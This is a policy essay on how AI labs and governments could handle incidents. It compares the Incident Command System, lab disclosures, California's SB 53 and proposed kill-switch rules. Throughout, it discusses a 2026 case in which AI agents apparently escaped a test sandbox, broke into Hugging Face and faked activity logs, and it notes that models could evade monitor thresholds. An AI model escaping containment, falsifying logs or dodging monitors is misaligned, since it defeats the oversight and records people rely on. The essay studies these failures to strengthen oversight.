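In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. The crews came from many agencies, which used different names for the same equipment and had radios that couldn't reach one another. It was often unclear who was in charge. Fire agencies and the US Forest Service spent the next few years designing a common system, and the federal government later made adopting it a condition of preparedness grants.

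Under ICS, an incident has one commander, who does every job they haven't delegated. On a small fire, one person may do everything. If the fire grows, the commander appoints chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and each supervisor directs roughly three to seven people. The commander needn't be the most senior person there. If several agencies have authority over the same incident, their leaders can form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives.

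The Google engineers' handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a version of ICS for outages. The last column below illustrates how a lab could fill the same roles.

| ICS role | In a wildfire | In Google's version | On a lab's on-call team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets objectives and assigns jobs | Same | Decides whether to pause or restrict the model |
| Operations chief | Directs the crews | Leads the only team allowed to change the system | Cuts off access, rolls the model back |
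| Planning chief | Tracks the fire and prepares the next shift's plan | Arranges handovers and records temporary changes | Keeps the timeline and the list of emergency restrictions |
| Logistics chief | Supplies food, fuel and equipment | Part of planning | Finds relief staff and computing power |
| Information and liaison officers | Inform the public and other agencies | One communications lead | Informs customers, affected outsiders and regulators |
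| Safety officer | Can stop unsafe acts by responders | No separate role | Checks whether a shutdown would endanger essential users |
| Finance chief | Tracks costs and claims for injury or damage | No separate role | Records losses and claims |

Google's version of the Incident Command System, which disaster agencies use, has no one to handle claims. That makes sense when the usual problem is a service outage. If a lab copied it, nobody on the response team would record what people outside the lab had lost, which would make it harder to compensate them later.

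Labs also need to adapt the handbook's advice on when to declare an incident. Google's engineers recommend declaring one if a second team has to help, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it. These criteria could miss a safety incident in which every service is running normally. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue in June 2026, customers had noticed nothing and the staff had already traced the suspicious activity. A lab could add a fourth criterion, such as whether a model has crossed a boundary it was meant to stay behind.

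ICS suggests another measure for the response phase, the time from the first signal to the moment a named person takes charge, which could be called time to command. Measuring it would expose cases in which several people saw an alert and each assumed someone else was handling it. Drills can also test handovers. Under Google's procedure, the old commander stays until the new one explicitly accepts the job, so an observer can count how many handovers follow this rule.

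*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined the system's use in nine disasters and concluded that it works best when the responders already belong to a community and the tasks are routine for them. Engineers at one company fit that description fairly well, but a group that also includes a victim's security team, a cloud provider and a regulator does not.

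### What the labs disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). Because a developer can break the law by departing from its own framework, it takes on more legal risk by making precise commitments than vague ones.

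OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is fairly vague about incidents. The company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how staff decide whether an event is an incident, grade its severity and notify the right teams. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate, contain the incident and look for the root cause. The framework sets no time limits for containment, names nobody who can stop a model and includes no drills of the plan. A review afterwards is optional, since OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed".

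OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. If a model broke into another company's servers, both plans would plausibly apply, and the framework does not specify who would then be in command. The 30-minute rule and the centralised response process that OpenAI announced in August 2026 partly fill these gaps.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades nine AI companies, asked them about five emergency capabilities:

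- rolling a model back worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year
- restricting what a model can do worldwide, tested in the past year
- at least one full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock roster
- a 24-hour line to the relevant government agencies for specific risks, such as biological ones

Five companies returned the survey.

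| Company | Answer on emergency response | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chose "other" and described rollback, restrictions, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Live drills, a named commander, the government line |
| Anthropic | Chose "other" and referred to its published policies | Which of the five it has |
| Z.ai (China) | Selected all five | Evidence for any of them |
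| Google DeepMind, Meta | None shown | Everything |

A company with a missing answer may still have a plan described in its own framework. Anthropic, for example, says its SB 53 framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. In its account of its voluntary commitments, it also says employees can report harmful uses of its services through an emergency alerting and response system.

OpenAI had given nearly the same answer to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. Both times, its example of a rollback was withdrawing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, that rollback was 13 months old, too old to count as a test in the past year. OpenAI may have run other tests since, but it didn't mention any.

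Z.ai gave the most complete answer, but it is among the hardest to check because the company has published no safety framework. The Institute's reviewers credited the company with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure but gave it a D− overall.

These accounts are least clear about who has the authority to stop a model. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. An incident commander needs to know before an emergency whether an order to stop the model can be overruled.

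A written plan may also be out of date. Staff may have forgotten procedures they learned long ago, or the models may have changed too much for the procedures to apply. According to The Future Society, experts at the London meeting in December 2025 warned that many organisations had not tested their AI response plans. Aviation and nuclear operators, by contrast, must routinely run simulated emergencies. The Future Society recommends that governments require major developers to show, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to incidents.

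### The lab owns the hazard

A lab can often shut off its model during an incident, while disaster agencies can't stop a hurricane and so put much of their effort into moving people out of its way. Containment time is therefore a fairer test of a lab than of a fire service, because how quickly a fire is contained depends heavily on the weather. It is a less fair test of a lab when the model has been stolen or openly released, because the lab can't shut off every copy.

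A lab owns the hazard, leads the response and keeps the record. In a flood, different organisations usually have these roles. A local authority may own the levee while the US Geological Survey runs the river gauge, so the levee's owner can't choose the flood's recorded start time. For an incident inside a lab, the company's own logs may be the only evidence of when events happened. The formulas for detection and containment time stay the same, but the person who sets the times used in them should come from outside the company, not just from outside the response team.

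Sometimes no single company has the full record of an incident. The Future Society points out that confidentiality terms typically prevent a developer and the businesses that build on its model from seeing each other's data. After an incident, each can plausibly claim that the harm began with the other. If they disagree about when the incident started, the report should give both times.

Disaster management has had this conflict of interest too. The US Army Corps of Engineers built much of the flood protection that failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, then organised a major investigation into the failure. But a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, and another working for the state of Louisiana ran their own investigations, so the public could compare the results. The outside reviewers of the July 2026 incidents, by contrast, worked at the labs' invitation.

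### No legal powers and no mutual aid

A state governor can order an evacuation and close roads. A lab can suspend its own customers, but it can't make a cloud company delete a stolen model or force another business to disconnect an infected server. Unless a government steps in, the lab depends on contracts and goodwill. When a step needs another party's help, the time the lab took to ask should therefore be measured separately from the time the other party took to act, as with a restart that needs government approval.

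An American state struck by a disaster can also ask other states for crews and equipment under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. The compact settles in advance who pays, who is liable and whether a nurse's licence from one state is valid in another.

AI developers have no comparable public agreement. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' information-sharing agreement led to concrete safety improvements in its first year, but the agreement doesn't cover lending investigators or computing power. Competition law may be one obstacle. The Future Society reports that antitrust concerns make rivals less willing to coordinate, and recommends legal protection for companies that share safety information.

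Labs lack mutual aid, so their spare capacity is worth measuring. Suppose a lab has six serious incidents a year at random times, and each occupies its only response team for ten days. When one incident begins, there is about a 15% chance that another will begin before the team has finished with it. The lab could report how many incidents it can handle at once, and test the figure by starting a second drill during the first.

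Mutual aid would help less if the same problem affected every developer at once. A hurricane in Florida leaves crews in Ohio free to travel, but a new way of bypassing safeguards could work on several companies' models on the same day. A mutual aid agreement would be more useful for a failure at one lab, or for a victim that needs an AI model to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face did.

### Thin duties to outsiders

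A disaster agency serves the people in the affected area, whether or not they have paid. A lab has contracts with its customers, but its duties to a company that its model has harmed are less clear. Data breach laws require notice in some cases. OpenAI's governance framework describes checking whether the law requires the company to report an incident and whether any other outreach is "advisable". Under that wording, whether to tell a victim can be a matter of judgement.

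New laws may strengthen the duty to inform governments first. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur. A government could receive such a report before the affected company knows about the incident. The notice metric therefore needs a separate line for people and organisations that aren't customers, showing how many were affected, how many the lab told, and how long they waited to be told.

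### A hazard that acts in minutes

On a large fire, an ICS team writes a new plan for each operational period, usually 12 or 24 hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went from one server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. If the responders had planned on the same schedule as a fire team, the agents could have gained that access before the second plan was ready.

Because AI incidents can move quickly, a lab needs to measure severe ones in minutes and know how much harm can occur before any person could reasonably act. It can estimate this in a drill by letting a harmless test agent run until the first responder has read the alert. If the agent has reached the simulated target by then, faster staff won't solve the problem, and the lab needs an automatic stop.

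Because the hazard can adapt, labs also have a reason for secrecy that flood planners lack. Publishing evacuation routes doesn't make a flood more dangerous, but if a lab published the exact threshold at which its monitor raises an alarm, attackers or a model that had read the document could stay just below it. Drill results are safer to publish than the settings the drills test. A lab can disclose that its staff met the time limit in nine of 12 drills without revealing how to avoid triggering the alarm.

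### Reviews that nobody has to publish

FEMA's failure to meet its payment targets is public because Congress requires federal agencies to report their performance every year. Auditors and legislators can also investigate those agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their incidents in 2026, but largely by choice.

European rules go further, but the reports are private. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious incident to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the root cause and the corrective actions, so a regulator could use them to calculate most of the phase metrics.

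Voluntary publication affects which results outsiders see, but not how the metrics are defined. A lab may write up only the incidents that have already become public, or those it handled well. It could show how selective it has been by reporting how many serious incidents it had, how many it reviewed, and how many of those reviews it published.

### Who pays for coordination?

Labs may also spend too little on coordinating their responses to incidents. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), argues that current policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do jointly if prevention failed. The policies' triggers for action are internal to each company and sorted by type of hazard. These triggers are poorly suited to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or to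 a model that copies itself out of a company but then does nothing obviously dangerous.

Mengesha explains the gap with the economics of public goods. Many people benefit from a coordinated response, while the costs fall on whoever must slow down or keep staff on standby. Suppose joint planning would cost a lab $10 million a year and reduce expected harm by $30 million, but only a fifth of that harm would fall on the lab. The lab would spend $10 million to save $6 million, so it would decline, even though taking part would leave society $20 million better off. It would have a financial reason to take part only if it bore more than a third of the harm, perhaps because the law made it liable.

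Companies may also have strategic reasons to stay vague. According to Mengesha, a published trigger limits managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. A badly chosen trigger can also raise false alarms, which damage its credibility, or miss incidents, which lets harm build up.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in three steps:

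1. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios, and a public authority maintains the collection.
2. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would then do, and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and tests them in exercises.

The scenarios could be widely available while access to the plans stayed restricted. A company might earn access to public computing power or government contracts by producing good plans. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

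The bond would have to be large. If pausing a model would cost a lab $50 million, a $10 million bond wouldn't change its decision. If outsiders would notice only half of all failures to act, the bond would have to exceed $100 million.

Mengesha has no figures for what labs spend on coordination, so the claim that they underinvest rests on incentives and the content of their policies. Supporting evidence from experiments on climate cooperation fits only partly. In those experiments, players stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster when they didn't know how much was needed. Companies could learn from a registry what the others planned to do, but not how much danger was too much.

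Mengesha also acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they couldn't or wouldn't carry out, that officials might mistake filed plans for readiness, and that companies or agencies might influence which scenarios are chosen. Mengesha still prefers an imperfect registry soon to a better one later. The smallest useful version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

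Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, the affected developer's own staff would lead the response and bring in outside investigators, lawyers or government agencies when necessary. The Forum also recommends building on the staff and procedures that companies already have for other kinds of incident. This has practical advantages because the developer has the logs and the controls, and its security team already has a way to reach staff at night.

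The Forum's approach depends on the developer knowing that it is involved. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. The registry could have included a plan for every developer to search its own records within 24 hours of a company reporting a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin. With that plan, OpenAI might have found the connection on July 17 instead of July 20 and stopped its tests two days before agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage. Hugging Face would have gained less, because the intrusion there had ended on July 13.

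The two proposals are compatible for most incidents. A developer can lead the response to a fault in its own model, while a registry covers cases where the source is unknown or several companies have to act. A registry limited to those cases would cost less than one that covered every incident. Exercises would soon show whether companies followed their plans.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Neither proposal resolves the conflict of interest that arises when a lab investigates itself. Two labs began to address it in late 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed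 scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator already inside a lab may see warning signs before anyone calls them an incident. Investigators who arrive afterwards depend more on what the company preserved and which dates it lets them examine. OpenAI's agreed scopes could create the same dependence if they exclude the on-call team's decisions or the alerts it dismissed.

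METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives an early indication of how independent outside review can be. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so its access to the company had not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In an incident review, the lab should at least leave the times and each decision-maker's role unredacted, since outsiders can't check the response without them.

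The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Examiners work for a public authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR's employees are at Anthropic by agreement. Government AI safety institutes can't easily take over the examiner's role either. The Future Society notes that governments set them up to give technical support, without enforcement powers, and that enforcement could damage the voluntary relationships that give them access to models.

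Labs could make embedded evaluators more useful by paging one of them along with the on-call staff for every severe alert. The evaluator would then have an independent record of the first signal and of any decision to dismiss it. An evaluator who thought the staff were wrong to keep a model running could raise the objection with the company's leaders and later tell the public, but couldn't order the company to stop the model.

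## What do governments do when an AI incident outgrows the lab?

An evaluator inside a lab can object when staff keep a dangerous model running, but only a government could force the company to stop running it. The government would need to learn about the incident in time and have the legal power to act. California took a step toward the first condition in January 2026, when it began requiring AI developers to report some incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

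### What developers must tell California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
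- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

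The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule will rarely provide early warning. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that somebody has been hurt or that catastrophic harm has occurred. If a model escaped and started breaking into a hospital's network, the law wouldn't require a warning until the harm began, unless the model had deceived its developer along the way.

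The law has a similar gap for stolen weights. If a thief copied a lab's most capable model, the lab would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which includes weight thefts that result in property damage.

The reporting form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to cover when the lab noticed or contained the incident, or who was harmed. With only the required information, an official couldn't calculate most of the phase metrics, though Cal OES seems free to ask for more.

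Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal that the public can also use. Hugging Face could have filed a report there in July, although it didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Cal OES can pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain reports through a records request. From January 2027, the agency must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. SB 53 doesn't give the agency power to inspect a lab or order a shutdown. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. "Large" means more than $500 million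 in annual revenue, so one penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Why the July break-in fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An agency spokesperson added that the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

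This is easy to accept for most of the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. Even the $100 million in computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested is only a tenth of the law's threshold for property damage.

The deception category is harder to dismiss. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to get around OpenAI's monitoring, the remaining question is whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't set out how to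 judge that.

Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI published its full report, so the agency may not have known about the logs. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but that doesn't help if it never filed one. Cal OES could reduce the problem by asking developers to reconsider borderline cases once their investigations finish.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an interest in defending the bill, but it would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual outside audits, and SB 53 requires neither. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

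The Frontier Model Forum warned that a broad duty to report could bury serious reports among trivial ones, which is a reasonable argument for a high threshold. But sorting the extra reports seems affordable for a state with California's budget, provided it can hire someone who understands them. If a wider rule produced 300 reports a year and an analyst needed two hours to sort each one, the work would take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year.

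The threshold also conflicts with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, California trusts companies to design their own risk management and then verifies what they claim. The reporting rule misses the best-documented AI incident of the year, so it isn't generating much of that evidence. The report lists how the state triages incident information among the early choices that will shape California's risk management for years, and says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the report's authors, now works at Cal OES.

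The first annual summary may show how large the gap is. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. A summary could therefore accurately list no incidents for 2026, and a reader who didn't know the reporting threshold would think none had occurred. A low total could also mean that companies aren't reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

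### How soon a government would hear

New York and the European Union have their own deadlines. The New York entry describes the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, as the governor signed it in December 2025. The last column hypothetically applies each deadline to the security incident OpenAI opened on July 5, 2026, six days before agents first leaked Hugging Face's data. SB 53 didn't cover that incident, and the other rules might not have either.

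| Rules | Who must report | First report due | The clock starts when | Due date for the July 5 incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | July 20 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | July 8 |
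| EU code of practice | Companies that sign the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The company learns that its model was involved | July 7 to July 20 |

New York's deadline would have required a report more than two days before the first leak, while California's would have allowed one nine days after it. But early notice might not have prevented the break-in. On July 8, OpenAI itself didn't understand what the message board meant, so its report might have described an overloaded service that engineers had already repaired.

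All three reporting deadlines start only when the company recognises something. OpenAI took about 55 days from the first internet access in May to link its models to the break-in. If the incident had been reportable and "discovery" meant making that link, a report filed 70 days after that first access would still have met California's deadline. Reporting deadlines don't speed up detection, so a government that wants to hear sooner also has to shorten the time it takes to detect incidents.

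A 15-day report is also too late to help with the response to an intrusion that spreads within hours, as the one at Hugging Face did. It can still help officials warn other companies and improve the rules, so the deadline mostly helps with recovery and the next round of mitigation.

### Proposals for wider reporting and a kill switch

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it on August 21, 2026. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the unauthorised internet access in May or an attack that wiped a company's data without exposing any of it.

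Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argues that monitoring costs weigh more on smaller developers and could shield OpenAI from competition, though he also thinks the protections may be necessary. OpenAI made the same point about small companies a year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules. Much of SB 53 already applies only to large developers, and California could limit a monitoring duty in the same way, but then a small lab with a dangerous model could leave it unmonitored.

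The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, asked officials whether the state should widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It also asked about placing independent verifiers inside labs and requiring a kill switch that those verifiers would test continually. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that the kill switch had been part of a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

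The officials' recommendations came out on November 18. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting
- require developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models
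- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors

None of these proposals binds developers yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The article quotes only supporters and draws on material from the governor's office, so it is a poor guide to how much opposition the plan will meet. The verifiers will also take time, since California has until May 1, 2027, just to publish the criteria and application procedures for them.

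California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has meanwhile used his existing powers. His office opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on November 16, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, LAist reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can address conduct that no reporting rule covers, but this one came four months after the break-in, too late to help contain it. It may change what labs do before the next incident.

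### What a shutdown order could do

When OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on July 20, 2026, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier and OpenAI had already begun stopping its tests. If California's shutdown power had existed then, an order that day would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped find the last running version of the model before July 29.

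The order would have been most useful between June 27, when a security tool raised an alert, and July 11, when the first leak occurred. Only OpenAI knew about the problem then, and it had no duty to tell anyone. Wider reporting therefore looks more valuable than the kill switch, or at least the state needs it first. But even a wider duty to report within 15 days of the June alert would have let OpenAI wait until July 12, a day after the first leak.

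When the federal government issued its order against Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could obey only by cutting off every customer. An order can be only as precise as the lab's controls. California would do better to require and test several kinds of restriction, such as disabling a model's tools or stopping only internal use, so that officials can order something other than a full shutdown. Each order should also specify who can lift it and on what evidence, since the lab's customers will be waiting for that decision.

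California can't switch off a Chinese company's servers or a copy of openly released weights on a private computer. It still has unusual influence because, according to the governor's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state.

### China's early-warning phase

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A Chinese standards body has extended this scheme to AI. The scheme differs from the American version mainly by combining mitigation with preparedness and making warning a separate phase.

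The Chinese scheme combines mitigation with preparedness, which can hide gaps in preparedness, but its separate warning phase is useful for AI. OpenAI's dismissal of the June alert falls between preparedness and response in the American scheme, because the escalation rules were weak but staff had started to investigate. In the Chinese scheme, it is clearly a failure of early warning. A lab that scored this phase separately would have to report how many warnings it received, how many it escalated and how many it wrongly dismissed.

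The Chinese phases also show how lopsided Western safety policies are. Capability thresholds, safeguards and limits on release belong to prevention, and monitors belong to early warning. Much less of the published material concerns response or recovery, which fits Mengesha's criticism that the policies concentrate on preventing harm. SB 53 may reinforce this imbalance. Of the ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, one is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and none mentions recovery.

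### When to escalate, and whom to call

The American proposals differ on when an incident becomes an emergency. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Officials could order the shutdown of models that endanger human life or the economy. In California, officials could shut down systems "they deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

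The terms "risky" and "dangerous" leave a lot to the judgment of the official on duty, who may have an hour to decide and little technical knowledge. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are precise, but nobody can apply them while an incident is unfolding, because the totals aren't known until later.

One way out is to base escalation on facts that an official can check during the incident. The steps below are an illustration:

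1. A model crosses a boundary inside the lab. The lab sends the state a confidential notice within a day.
2. The model enters a system that belongs to someone else. The lab also tells the owner, and a state duty officer opens a case.
3. The lab can't show within 24 hours that it has stopped every copy. The state contacts cloud companies and asks other developers to search their records.
4. Lives or essential services are in danger, and the lab can't or won't stop the model. The state orders a shutdown.

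The Hugging Face case would have reached step 1 in late May and step 2 on July 11, though the lab didn't know about step 2 until July 20. It would have reached step 3 on July 21, because OpenAI was still finding a running version of the model on July 29. It would never have reached step 4, but a model copying itself onto a power company's computers could go straight to it.

These steps set a low threshold for sharing information and a high one for coercion, because an unnecessary notice takes a few hours of work, while an unnecessary shutdown can interrupt service for weeks. Their main weakness is step 1, which relies on the lab to notice and admit that a model has crossed a boundary. The lab would find a crossing harder to ignore if an evaluator received the same alerts as the on-call staff.

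The state also has to decide whom to call. California's AI reporting portal is on the pages of its Cybersecurity Integration Center, and Snow works in Cal OES's Homeland Security Division. These are the right people for a break-in like the one in July. They would be less useful if a user had obtained a pathogen design from a model, which calls for public health officials, or if a chatbot were encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves. Even when an escaped model behaves like a hacker, a cyber team could focus on the wrong thing out of habit. It would look for an intruder to lock out, but the most important facts, such as what task the model was trying to complete and where else copies are running, are in the developer's records.

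The case for using existing plans is still strong. Cyber and emergency teams already have legal authority and staff who answer the phone at night, while a new AI emergency body would have few real incidents to practise on. The consequences of an AI incident are often familiar too, since a hospital without power needs generators whether the cause was a storm or an AI agent. Cal OES also knows which systems matter most. A 2024 law, SB 896, requires it to expand its work on the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024).

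A separate AI plan would also bring back the hazard-by-hazard planning that comprehensive emergency management was meant to replace. It seems better to keep one emergency plan and add an AI section that lists a contact at every major developer and specialists for each kind of harm, and sets a rule for who decides whether a model has really stopped. The state would then need to run an exercise in which an AI system is the cause and the usual cyber team should not lead.

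### Deadlines for telling, none for fixing

Sorting the rules by phase shows where governments have set obligations so far:

| | Before an incident | During the response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, and summaries of internal-use risks, by default every three months | Notice within 15 days or 24 hours | No separate duty |
| EU code of practice | Not compared here | Notice within 2 to 15 days | Corrective actions described in a final report, due within 60 days of resolution |
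| November proposals for California | State standards and independent testing | Wider reporting, verified shutdown protocols, state shutdown orders | Not in the governor's summary |

SB 53 sets no limit on how long a developer can take to contain an incident, warn a victim or repair the harm. A lab could report an incident on day 15, leave the model running for the rest of the month and still comply, unless its own framework promised something faster. The European deadline for a final report is the closest to a recovery measure, but it falls 60 days after the incident is resolved, however long that takes.

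Governments set performance standards for other emergencies, such as FEMA's target for first payments and the 7-1-7 limit on completing an early response. California's proposed shutdown protocols could become the first such standard for frontier AI if the Legislature sets a deadline for stopping a model. The governor's summary includes a verification requirement but no deadline.

Because labs could game a time limit on real incidents, California could apply it to drills instead. An independent verifier would arrive unannounced, ask the lab to shut down a harmless test model everywhere it is running, and time the slowest shutdown. If the limit were two hours and a partner's copy took nine, the lab would have to fix the delay before the verifier came back. On the same visit, the verifier could test recovery by giving the lab a list of invented victims and checking how many it contacted and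 how soon.
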